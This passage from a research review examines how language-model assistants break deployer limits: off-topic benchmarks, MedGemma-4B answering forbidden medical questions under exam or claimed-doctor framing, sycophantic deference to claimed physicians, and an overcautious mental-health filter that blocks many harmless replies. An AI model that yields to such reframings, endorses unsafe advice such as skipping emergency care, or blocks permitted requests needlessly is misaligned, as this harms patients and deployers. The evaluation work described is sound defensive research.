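| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.9 | 95.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.1 | 91.9 | 83.2 |
| Phi-4 15B | 70.3 | 86.8 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 24B | 80.0 | 88.7 | 84.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.8 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 71.4 | 83.6 |

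A few lines of text raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions from 4.21% to 85.43%, and the model still accepted 98.29% of permitted questions. It could evidently recognise most of the disguised questions as off-topic but had failed to apply the policy to them.

Other models improved their refusals but also refused far too many permitted questions. Under P-ground, the share of permitted questions accepted fell from 73.71% to 37.14% for Gemma-3 27B and from 96.67% to 56.57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In Hindi, Mistral 24B accepted 18.57%. The paper's text swaps the names of the two remedies when discussing the closed models, so a reader relying on it would choose P-ground for Flash-Lite and make that assistant worse.

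Both full instructions, given in the appendix, also require the model to state "Yes" or "No" before it answers, and Q-ground asks for a one-sentence explanation as well. These requirements may explain part of the gain. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of restating the policy from the effect of forcing an explicit decision. A deployer can use the combination without knowing which part works, but should first measure false refusals on its own assistant.

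OffTopicEval also did not test the remedies against attacks designed to defeat them. It reused the earlier disguised questions, which were written without knowledge of the added instruction. A user who knew about the instruction could write a question that still looked like part of the job when reduced to its shortest form. The remedies are themselves the same kind of text as the prompt they reinforce.

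OffTopicEval also tests activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it generates text. The paper describes the benefit as small, though scores rose by 2.6 to 17.1 points across three models and two assistants. Much of the gain came from plain questions. For example, one model's banking assistant gained 14.4 points but still answered 94% of the disguised questions. The method also needs a separate search for the best settings for each model and task. A brief attempt to train two models to recognise their scope lowered both scores.

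*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) tested a different method that amplifies the system prompt's influence on the choice of each token. On OffTopicEval, the method raised Llama-3.1 8B's score from 17.58 to 38.01. The refusal rate rose from 17.93% to 44.05% on plain questions, but only from 1.37% to 3.08% on disguised ones. Without the method, the model's result was close to what Lei and colleagues found, so it is less likely that their setup caused the model's poor result.

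### Harmless questions and serious limits

Lei and colleagues cite an Air Canada case to illustrate the risk of an assistant answering forbidden but harmless questions. A tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. But the chatbot gave wrong information about the airline's own fares, a permitted topic, and a model with a perfect operational safety score could make the same mistake.

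In the two-turn experiment, one violation made further violations more likely, which gives some support to their view that such answers are a warning sign of worse failures. But the experiment used only harmless questions, and the benchmark contains no serious requests, such as one for a dose. It therefore cannot show whether a model that answers an arithmetic question would also answer a serious request.

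Claude 3.5 Haiku's results point against the claim. It refused only 7.90% of plain forbidden questions but 77.96% of disguised ones. If answering the plain questions showed that the model had lost its ability to enforce the policy, it should have done even worse on the disguised ones. It may instead have treated open, harmless questions as not worth refusing and elaborate pretexts as suspicious. That would still be a failure, since the deployer asked for both to be refused, but a different one from being unable to enforce a limit.

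A better test would put harmless and serious requests to the same assistants and check whether the models that fail on one also fail on the other. Šléher et al. report the rejection rate for unsafe content separately from the overall rate, which also includes harmless questions on unsupported topics. Until someone runs that comparison on assistants like these, a low OffTopicEval score is good evidence that a model will answer off-topic questions, but weak evidence about whether it will fail in more serious ways.

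### Models released since the benchmark

The published OffTopicEval results do not include models released in 2026, so the closest evidence for those models comes from related tests. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) measures whether models follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. In one series of its tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 throughout, Opus 4.7 scored between 91.3 and 100, and GPT 5.4 on its low setting scored between 82.6 and 99.8. Together with OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra, these scores suggest that the best current models, though not necessarily the cheaper ones, would do well on OffTopicEval's fixed questions.

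Results are much less reassuring for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents built on eight models, giving them a goal and a stated scope of work. They stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the most capable models differed widely from one another. An instruction that keeps a chatbot on topic may therefore not keep an agent within scope when going outside it would be a faster way to reach the goal.

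## MedGemma-4B: measuring violations of a medical model's stated limits

In *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, Buskila (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model that anyone can download, on 250 forbidden questions. These included requests for a dose and were more serious than OffTopicEval's forbidden questions, which were all harmless. By the study's main measure, the model gave a forbidden answer in 38.0% of its responses. This rate varied greatly with the topic, the wording of the question and the choice of judge.

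### Where the five limits come from

Buskila tested for five behaviours: naming a specific dose, giving a definite diagnosis, prescribing a treatment, saying whether two drugs are safe together, and telling someone they can skip emergency care. Buskila attributes the limits on all five to MedGemma's model card, the developer's description of the model's purpose and weaknesses. According to Buskila, the card also says the model should refuse unsafe requests.

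Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* contains neither the list nor the instruction to refuse. It states more generally that the model's outputs "are not intended to directly inform clinical diagnosis", patient management or treatment, and that developers must adapt and validate the model for their own use. The copy Buskila cites, Google's *medgemma 4b it*, has the same wording. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans the unlicensed practice of medicine, but it applies to the model's users and does not set rules for its answers.

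The five limits are therefore Buskila's own reading of some general warnings. They are still useful to test because a hospital might well set the same ones. But Google does not claim to have trained the model to follow them, so a violation means the model gave an answer a hospital would probably forbid. It does not necessarily mean a safeguard failed.

### Six ways of asking

Buskila generated 50 questions for each behaviour by filling templates from lists of drugs, conditions, symptoms and emergencies. Every question asks for something forbidden. The model received each one in six forms:

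- the plain question
- the same question repeated three times
- the question with a command to answer it
- the question with a command to disregard what the model knows
- the question presented as part of a medical exam
- the question with a claim that the user's doctor has already given an opinion, which is always an unsafe one

None of these takes any technical skill. The model answered every version three times because its answers vary between runs, for a total of 5 × 50 × 6 × 3 = 4,500 responses. The main judge, a language model, sorted them into refusals (57.4%), hedges (4.6%) and violations (38.0%). An answer that gave the forbidden content counted as a violation even if it came with a disclaimer.

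The table shows the violation rates as percentages. It averages the two commands, which had similar results.

| Topic | Plain | Repeated | Commands | Exam | Doctor's opinion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping emergency care | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| Treatment | 5.3 | 12.0 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 47.3 | 14.9 |
| Dose | 17.3 | 36.0 | 18.7 | 71.3 | 36.0 | 33.0 |
| Diagnosis | 32.9 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 59.3 | 54.2 |
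| Drug interactions | 87.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 50.7 | 83.2 |
| All topics | 29.0 | 37.3 | 32.4 | 53.1 | 43.7 | 38.0 |

The topic of a request affected the violation rate more than its framing did. The model almost never told anyone to skip emergency care, but it gave verdicts on drug interactions most of the time, even when the user simply asked. A deployer who saw only the overall violation rate of 38.0% would overestimate the risk in emergency care and badly underestimate the risk in drug interactions.

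The exam framing raised violations most on questions that resemble real exam items, from 17.3% to 71.3% for doses and from 32.9% to 84.0% for diagnoses. It had no effect on emergencies. The doctor's opinion was the only framing that weakened the limit on emergency care.

Crude commands had little effect overall. Buskila compared each altered question with its plain version and counted how often the model switched from mostly obeying the limit to mostly breaking it, or the reverse. Neither command had a statistically significant effect on this test, whereas the exam framing changed 69 of the 250 questions for the worse and 2 for the better. A regression on the individual responses did find small effects for the commands, and both clearly raised violations on diagnosis.

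The two most effective attacks look like ordinary questions, so Buskila concludes that a deployer who blocks obvious override commands would stop the attacks that barely work but miss these two.

### The effect of claimed authority

On drug interactions, quoting a doctor's opinion appeared to make the model safer, cutting violations from 87.3% to 50.7%. Buskila suggests that asking the model whether it agrees invites it to push back. The scoring may also explain part of the drop. When a user asks a plain question, any definite verdict on the two drugs counts as a violation, even a correct warning. When the user quotes a doctor, the judge's instructions focus on whether the model endorses the doctor's claim, so correctly rejecting the claim may not count as a violation.

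If drug interactions are left out, the average violation rate rises from 14.4% for plain questions to 42.0% for questions that include a doctor's opinion, close to the 43.5% for the exam framing. But the doctor's authority may not explain the whole increase, because those questions also supply a wrong answer and ask what the model would recommend. Either could increase violations without any mention of a doctor.

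Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) separated these factors in *Why LLMs Give In* by keeping the false medical claim the same and changing only who made it. They ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, and a licensed physician checked the false claims. When users challenged a model's correct answer, it gave in 5.05% of the time if the user claimed to be a layperson and 9.01% of the time if the user claimed to be a physician. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for a claimed physician as for a layperson, 2.19 times as high for a claimed medical student, and 1.23 times as high for a claimed nurse.

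*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports a similar effect from comparing the same wrong diagnosis with and without a specialist's endorsement. The odds that a model would adopt the diagnosis were 2.92 times as high with the endorsement.

Newer models are still susceptible to persuasion. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, measured how often a model switched to a clinician's answer when it differed from the model's own. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 3.5% for a medical student to 14.4% for a specialist. For Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus, it rose only from 3.1% to 5.8%.

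Some of this deference is useful. When the specialist was right, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose by 8.8 percentage points, so a hospital may want its doctors' assistant to take their views seriously. But a public chatbot cannot tell whether the user, or the doctor the user quotes, is real. These three studies measured whether models abandon a correct answer, which is not quite the same as breaking a deployer's limit.

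Ping and colleagues found that models gave in more often to challenges made after a correct answer (6.99%) than to false claims in the opening question (2.53%). Invented sources made models more likely to give in at the start of a conversation but less likely later. Buskila tested only single messages, so a user who keeps arguing could succeed more often than the study's figures suggest.

### Three judges and how far they agree

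Buskila scored every response with three automated judges that work in different ways:

- The main judge is a 20-billion-weight language model from OpenAI, which applies written criteria to each response.
- The second is a program that searches for text patterns, such as a number followed by a unit or a typical phrase of refusal. It is easy to inspect but cannot tell a quoted claim from an endorsed one.
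- The third is an entailment model, trained to decide whether one passage implies another. It checks whether the response implies that the assistant gave the forbidden advice.

The table gives the violation rate under each judge, as a percentage.

| Framing | Language model | Text patterns | Entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29.0 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| Command to answer | 32.1 | 16.1 | 4.7 |
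| Command to disregard knowledge | 32.7 | 20.9 | 3.1 |
| Repeated | 37.3 | 16.9 | 4.3 |
| Doctor's opinion | 43.7 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| Exam | 53.1 | 33.3 | 9.9 |

All three judges gave the same label to only 36.1% of responses. Simple agreement can mislead, though, because judges who label at random also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two judges each mark 30% of responses as violations. By chance they would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of them. If they agreed on 69%, kappa would be (0.69 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.26. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges, was 0.26 in Buskila's study.

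Buskila therefore puts more trust in the ranking of the framings than in the rates themselves. This makes sense if each judge makes the same kinds of error throughout. Let v be the true violation rate, s the share of real violations that a judge catches, and f the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate m is then

$$m = sv + f(1 - v) = f + (s - f)v$$

As long as s is greater than f, and both stay the same for every framing, a higher true rate always produces a higher measured rate. A judge that catches half of all violations (s = 0.5) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest (f = 0.05) would measure true rates of 30% and 50% as 18.5% and 27.5%, which are far too low but in the right order.

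The argument fails when a framing changes how the answers are worded, because s and f then change as well. This seems to have happened with the doctor's opinion, which ranks second under the language model, last under text patterns and first under the entailment model. Buskila warns that the text patterns might mistake a quoted claim for an endorsement, but that error would raise the rate, and the rate fell. The command to disregard knowledge also moves from second place to last. The only finding that holds under all three judges is that the exam framing produces more violations than the plain question, which is narrower than what the study claims.

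Other evaluations have had the same problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, making Haiku the less resistant model instead of the more resistant one.

Automated judges can also exaggerate how often attacks succeed. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 attack responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and considered only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful. On a balanced sample, four other automated judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Some of those attacks produce garbled text, which is harder to judge than MedGemma's fluent answers. However, in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*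 (2026), human reviewers found failures that automated scoring missed, particularly where fluent wording hid the lack of a necessary safety step.

The usual way to check a judge is to compare its labels with human labels on a sample. Ping and colleagues did this with 480 trials. One of the researchers and a physician each labelled the trials, and the judge reached a kappa of 0.866 against their reconciled labels. Buskila reports no such comparison, so we cannot tell from the study which of its three judges is most accurate.

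### The uncertainty in a rate

Even with a perfect judge, the measured rates would be uncertain because a test covers only a sample of possible responses. Buskila gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate. If the test were repeated on many new samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The model never advised skipping emergency care in the 150 responses to questions with a command to answer. The simplest formula for an interval would put the true rate at exactly zero, which 150 responses cannot establish. Buskila uses the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem. For an observed rate p in n responses, its upper limit is

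$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} + z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When p is zero, this reduces to

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{3.84}{150 + 3.84} \approx 2.5\%$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1 in 40, which would matter a lot to a service that receives thousands of such questions.

The real uncertainty is larger because the 150 responses are not independent. They come from 50 questions asked three times each, and the three answers usually agreed. If the repetitions added no information, the effective sample size would be 50 and the upper limit would be 7.1%. The questions also overlap, since all 50 draw on a list of 14 emergencies. Buskila accounts for the repetitions when comparing framings but not in the intervals for individual cells.

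Small samples also make it hard to compare systems. In *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, five raters scored five chatbots' answers to 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis, a common infection. They rated 4 of ChatGPT's answers as unsafe or potentially unsafe, a rate of 6.6% with an interval from 2.6% to 15.7%. The worst chatbot's rate was 14.8%, but the differences among the five were not statistically significant.

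A confidence interval also doesn't show whether the testers chose representative questions. Ping and colleagues found that susceptibility varied more between questions than between models. When an earlier answer was challenged, the odds of a model giving in were about 16 times as high on a question where models gave in easily as on an average question. For a model that gave in easily, the odds were 5.6 times those of an average model. A deployer may therefore learn more by testing one model on its own users' questions than by comparing several models on someone else's questions.

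### Breaking a rule and causing harm

Asked whether a patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner, can safely take ibuprofen as well, MedGemma replied that this is generally not safe without consulting a doctor. The warning is medically correct, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Buskila still counts it as a violation, because the limit forbids the model from giving any verdict on a pair of drugs.

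Two other responses count as one violation each. Under the exam framing, the model invented a daily warfarin dose for a six-month-old baby. The total it gave for a 7 kg baby was about 700 times what its own dose per kilogram implied. In the other case, a user described a seizure lasting more than five minutes and claimed that a doctor had advised staying at home. The model told the user to follow the doctor's guidance.

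Buskila acknowledges that the violation rate measures whether the model follows a policy, not how much harm it does. Drug interactions have by far the highest violation rate, though many of those answers may be correct warnings. Without that topic, the overall rate falls from 38.0% to 26.7%.

A refusal can also be harmful. If the assistant declines to discuss ibuprofen, it keeps to its limit, but the patient may take the drug anyway and bleed. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured harm directly, using 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists and 1,000 variants of them. For 4,249 possible actions, panels of three physicians rated the harm of taking the action if it was inappropriate or omitting it if it was necessary. An automated grader then matched each system's advice to these ratings.

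The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested. A model that refused every question would therefore do worst on this test, even though its violation rate on Buskila's test would be 0%.

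The comparison has limits because the cases came from doctors who needed a full management plan, and the automated grader was strict about omissions. A public assistant that declines to answer but sends the patient to a pharmacist provides some help. A hospital should still record both whether its assistant refuses and what it offers when it does.

### Legal advice and expert reviewers

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, measured a comparable limit in law. In the United States, anyone may give general legal information, but most states allow only licensed lawyers to apply the law to a particular person's situation. The researchers turned each of 65 court cases about unlicensed legal help into a conversation with three requests. They based the marking criteria on the judges' reasoning, which is a firmer source for the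 limit than Buskila's reading of a model card.

The researchers tested 23 chatbots and collected 26,910 responses, of which 58.4% gave legal advice. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1. Two of the researchers, who had written the criteria themselves, independently labelled 102 responses and did not always agree on which ones counted as legal advice (kappa 0.78). The automated judge's kappa with each of them was about 0.6.

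Four practising attorneys then reviewed ten conversations each and found faults that counting violations would not reveal. Chatbots did not ask people injured in car accidents about neurological symptoms. Chatbots also explained how to stop a foreclosure sale without finding out whether the owner could afford to keep the house. One chatbot asked an immigrant for details such as arrest history, which lawyer–client confidentiality would not protect.

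Violations can also increase because a developer changes its mind about a limit. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic rewrote the document that describes how its models should behave, and the new version no longer treats legal advice as something to avoid. The two models differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the new policy caused the increase. But a law firm that relied on the older model's caution would have to set the limit itself after upgrading.

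### One small model without safeguards

Buskila tested a single model with four billion weights, in English, with questions built from templates. Google warns that MedGemma may be more sensitive to prompt wording than the general model it is based on, so the large effects of framing may not carry over to other models. Google now offers a newer version, MedGemma 1.5.

The test included no permitted questions, so it did not measure how often the model refuses questions it should answer. Buskila also ran the model without the filters or software checks that a hospital could add, such as the fixed drug list in Utah's prescription pilot. The results therefore describe the model before developers adapt it, and Google tells them not to use it in that form. Buskila recommends filters, answers that cite their sources, and refusal rules that apply regardless of any authority a user claims, but did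 not test whether any of these would lower the violation rate.

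## Mental-health chatbots: turning clinicians' judgement into checkable rules

In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) built and tested a rule-based filter for mental-health chatbots, one of the safeguards that Buskila recommended. Two clinicians settled the rules, a language model answers factual questions about each exchange, and ordinary software applies the rules to the answers. Unlike a filter trained on labelled examples, this one lets anyone read the rules and trace a verdict to a specific rule. It was extremely cautious, altering or blocking 89% of the replies to a set of borderline health questions, and the researchers do not consider it ready for users.

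### Tessa and its approved script

Experts can lose control of a chatbot's limits after approving them. This happened with Tessa, which psychologists built to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit. Tessa could only choose from prewritten replies until 2022, when Cass, the company that ran it, added a feature that generated new ones.

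Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the chatbot Tessa gave Sharon Maxwell a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit when she tried it in May 2023. Maxwell had struggled with an eating disorder for years. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after receiving her screenshots.

NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the organisation about the new feature, while Cass's founder said the contract covered it. An earlier complaint, from October 2022, was that Tessa had urged a user to replace crisps with "healthy" snacks. Cass said this text was prewritten, but a psychologist who had helped lead the original team denied that her team wrote it. A script therefore protects users only if experts approve every reply in it and every later change.

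### Who wrote the four rules

Lyu and colleagues drafted four rules from published guidelines. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, both on the research team, then marked example messages independently and corrected the draft rules. When their marks showed that a rule was unclear, one of the trainees settled its meaning in writing.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires of the reply |
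|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | In a crisis, or in any conversation about self-harm | It must contain 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers |
| Referral | When severity is moderate or higher | It must suggest a licensed medical or mental-health professional |
| Medication | Always | It must not name a medicine and give a dose or instructions for taking it |
| Non-reinforcement | In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating | It must not give a numeric target or affirm the behaviour |

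The fourth rule would probably have blocked the targets that Tessa gave Maxwell. The snack advice contained no number and might have passed.

The rules also have deliberate gaps and some flaws. A reply may always validate a person's feelings, as long as it does not affirm the harmful behaviour. A reply that warns that a calorie target is too low still breaks the fourth rule if it quotes the number, because both clinicians preferred the cautious reading. The medication rule has a gap that would matter to the hospital with the dose limit. If the user names the medicine and the reply gives a dose for "it", the rule does not apply, because the reply itself has not named a medicine.

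### From a message to a verdict

The filter checks a reply after the chatbot has written it and before the user would see it. It works in four steps:

1. Llama-3.3 70B reads the user's message and the reply, and answers sixteen fixed questions. For example, it grades the user's distress and decides whether the reply names a medicine.
2. A program replaces one of the answers by searching the reply for 988 or 911.
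3. The program calculates the severity and tests the four rules.
4. If the reply lacks only a referral, the program keeps it and adds a line suggesting one. If the reply breaks any other rule, the program replaces it with a fallback message.

The clinicians have not yet approved the wording of the added line or the fallback messages, and nobody has evaluated their effect on users.

Severity depends on three components. The first is whether there is any crisis signal: signs of intended harm, an acute spike in distress about one's own life, a mention of lethal means, or a question about quantities of medication. The other two are the person's distress, d, and how far their symptoms impair daily life, f, each graded none, mild, moderate or high.

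$$\text{severity} = \begin{cases} \text{crisis} & \text{if any crisis signal is present} \\ \max(d, f) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A reply breaks the crisis rule, C₁, when

$$C_1 = (\text{severity} = \text{crisis} \;\lor\; \text{context} = \text{self-harm}) \;\land\; \lnot\,\text{number present}$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

The sixteen answers allow only 393,216 valid combinations, so the researchers could check them all. Every combination leads to exactly one outcome, and a reply passes only if it breaks no rule. They also used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples to a logical statement, to prove seven properties of the rules. They can rerun the proofs within seconds of revising a rule, so they would notice if the change broke a proved property. The proofs don't show whether the language model, which supplies fifteen of the sixteen answers,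 read the conversation correctly.

### The self-injury rule, from question to test case

In a pilot with 19 messages, the clinicians agreed least often on when the crisis rule was relevant. A message about self-injury showed that one reason was a gap in the draft rule, which covered harm to oneself but did not specify whether that included self-injury without any wish to die. One clinician decided that such self-injury counted as harm to oneself but disordered eating did not. The researchers added the condition "context = self-harm" to the formula and proved that disordered eating alone, below the level of a crisis, never triggers the rule.

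Suppose a user writes that they have begun to injure themselves again but do not want to die. The chatbot answers kindly and suggests a therapist. The model records moderate distress, a self-harm context, no crisis signal, a referral and no crisis number. The draft rule allows this reply because the distress is only moderate and the reply contains a referral, but the revised rule blocks it unless it includes 988. The revised rule would allow the original reply if the message had been about skipping meals instead.

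When the researchers applied the revised rule to answers they had already extracted from 294 conversations, it changed 5 outcomes, all from a pass to a block. After they reworded the questions to the model, the same condition affected 42 outcomes. The model may flag self-harm too often, so some of those 42 blocks could be mistakes.

Searching for a number is reliable but crude. The filter would pass a reply that told the user not to call 988 but block one that recommended a crisis line only by name. Outside the United States, it would also block replies that gave the correct local number.

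### The filter against a judge with the same rules

The 294 conversations, each with one message and one reply, came from the public data of *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how language models handle mental-health crises. The clinicians had labelled 94 of the messages. The researchers chose the other 200 to cover harmless messages, direct crises, indirect requests for information, and cases likely to test the last two rules.

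They compared the filter with the same Llama model acting as a judge, which read the full text of the rules and gave verdicts directly. The judge did not receive the result of the search for 988 or 911.

| Measure | Filter | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a crisis number that the reply already contained | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False crisis alarms | 39 of 81 (48.1%) | 23 of 81 (28.4%) |
| Missed crisis violations | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
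| Blocked replies to harmless messages | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Time per conversation | 14.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The two methods reached the same outcome in only 104 conversations (35.4%). In the largest group of disagreements, 55 conversations, the judge called for a crisis number that was already in the reply. When the researchers asked the same model whether those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, it found one in 54. A model can evidently recognise a fact and still misapply a rule about it. Correcting this error would raise the agreement to only 41.5%, so the methods also differ in other ways.

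The judge was better at leaving harmless conversations alone. Neither result is much evidence of how often crises are missed, because 2 misses in 13 cases are compatible with a true miss rate from about 4% to 42%, by the Wilson formula.

The judge reported 106 violations of the fourth rule. A researcher reviewed 20 of them and found that 19 contained neither a numeric target nor approval of the behaviour. The other was a real violation that the filter had missed. Both the judge and the filter missed three other numeric targets.

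The clinicians' labels are uncertain. Across the 94 messages, their agreement on which rules were relevant ranged from a kappa of 0.50 for referrals to 0.88 for medication, although the medication figure is based on only five relevant messages. They disagreed about some aspect of 52 messages, for which the researchers used the more experienced clinician's labels. Scoring against the other clinician's labels did not change the direction of any result.

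The evaluation used no adversarial prompts, so it gives no violation rate for users who try to override the limits. Arguing would not change the rules, but such a user could mislead the system about the facts, for instance by convincingly playing down a crisis, much as the Utah patient hides bleeding.

### The cost of treating the unknown as dangerous

When the model cannot determine a fact, the filter defaults to the higher-risk answer. It treats an unclear crisis signal as present, unclear distress as high, and an unclear context as self-harm. The researchers designed this policy, not the clinicians.

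To measure how often the filter interferes with harmless requests, they tested it on 500 prompts from a benchmark of false refusals. The benchmark contains health questions that sound risky but that most filters in a panel classified as harmless. The filter passed only 56 replies unchanged, added a referral to 364 and blocked 80. In 359 of the 364 cases, it added the referral because the model could not grade the person's distress or impairment.

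An earlier version blocked 6.0% of these replies (95% interval 4.2% to 8.4%), compared with 16.0% (13.0% to 19.5%) for the final one. Little of the increase came from the clinicians' new rules. The researchers had also reworded the question about acute distress, and in 56 cases the model did not give a clear yes or no, so the software treated them all as crises. The researchers could trace the problem to this one question, which would be much harder with a judge that gives only a verdict, but users would still have lost their answers.

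If the filter had treated unknown facts as harmless, it would have blocked 24 replies and passed 471 unchanged. If it had sent every conversation with an unknown fact to a person for review, it would have sent 431 of the 500. The clinicians saw these figures and kept the cautious policy. The researchers have no evidence that this policy catches crises the alternatives would miss.

### Risk that builds over several turns

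Caution about unknown facts does not help when a message seems clear but is misleading on its own. For example, a user might mention giving away a pet, say several messages later that their affairs are in order, and finally thank the chatbot and say goodbye. A filter that checks only the last message would detect a polite farewell and no unknown facts that call for caution.

The chatbot's own behaviour can also change during a conversation. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 with 50 simulated patients, who applied pressure for up to 20 turns. When the patients followed a fixed plan, the chatbots crossed a boundary in 87.3% of conversations, on average at turn 9.2. When the patients adapted to each reply, the rate was about the same (88%), but the average was turn 4.6. About half of the breaches were false reassurance,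 such as a promise that the person would definitely be fine.

Length alone could produce a rate this high, because an independent 10% risk at each turn compounds to about 88% over 20 turns. But length does not explain why the adaptive patients succeeded in half the time. GPT-5.2 both played the patients and judged the replies, so the exact rates are less certain than the difference in timing. The researchers manually reviewed conversations from only 20 of the patients.

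A filter can instead read the whole conversation. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested one developed at Sword Health. A small classifier reads the conversation so far, and a second model confirms or rejects its alarms. If an alarm is confirmed, the chatbot receives clinical instructions for its next reply. Five psychologists labelled 662 simulated conversations. The filter detected 92% of the conversations that contained risk and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. With the filter, the estimated chance of a proper response to risk rose from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat.

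The filter was less accurate about timing. It flagged only 57% of the turns that the psychologists marked, and in about 35% of the risky conversations its first alarm came at least one turn late. The psychologists often disagreed about timing too. When at least two of them saw risk in a conversation, they agreed on the turn where the risk began 61% of the time.

Written rules can also cover several turns. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, describes TemporalGuard, a system that converts messages into facts and tests rules about everything said so far. With it, the crisis rule could require 988 if any earlier message had contained a crisis signal. But the rule could not combine several faint signals unless the clinicians specified how to add them up.

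### Keeping a conversation in a safe region

Ramnauth and colleagues propose a more general approach from robotics, where engineers define a region in which a machine must stay and restrict its movements so that it never leaves. In a conversation, the state s<sub>t</sub> is everything relevant at turn t, such as the dialogue so far and the user's mood. The chatbot's reply a<sub>t</sub> and unpredictable influences ξ<sub>t</sub>, including the user's reaction, determine the next state:

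$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \xi_t)$$

The chatbot may give only those replies that keep the conversation in the safe region S<sub>safe</sub>, whatever happens next:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s_t) = \{\, a : f(s_t, a, \xi) \in S_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } \xi \in \Xi \,\}$$

where Ξ is the set of possible influences. If the conversation starts in the safe region and such a reply always exists, it stays there.

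Engineers can often calculate f for a robot arm, but nobody has an equation for how a distressed person will react. For someone in crisis, there may be no reply that is safe however they react. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that neither f nor the safe region is known precisely, and claim no formal guarantee.

Their practical version, the Grounded Observer, scores each proposed reply before the user receives it. For example, a rule might require an empathy score of at least 0.50 whenever the user's frustration is high, with a tolerance of 0.05. A reply scoring 0.47 would pass, but one scoring 0.21 would go back to the model for another attempt. Some scores cover the whole conversation, so the observer can respond to rising frustration that no single message reveals.

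The researchers have used versions of the observer in three projects: a small-talk agent, a robot that helped autistic adults practise conversation at home, and a robot that helped schoolchildren calm down. In the small-talk project, a model guided only by a prompt drifted towards giving information and advice, and the observer reduced this. The researchers say the projects show that the design can work in practice, not that it outperforms other methods. None of the projects tested a chatbot for people at risk of suicide.

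For that use, they propose an untested addition in which a model simulates the user's likely next messages and the observer rejects replies that tend to lead to danger. In their example, a user says that nobody would care if they disappeared, and the chatbot gently suggests some rest. The reply sounds kind, but the simulation might show the user moving closer to suicide. Lyu and colleagues' cautious filter might block this reply without any simulation, because the user's message already contains the warning. Simulation would help more when the warning signs are spread across several messages, but its usefulness would depend on how realistically a model can imitate a person in distress.

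### How much clinical judgement fits into rules

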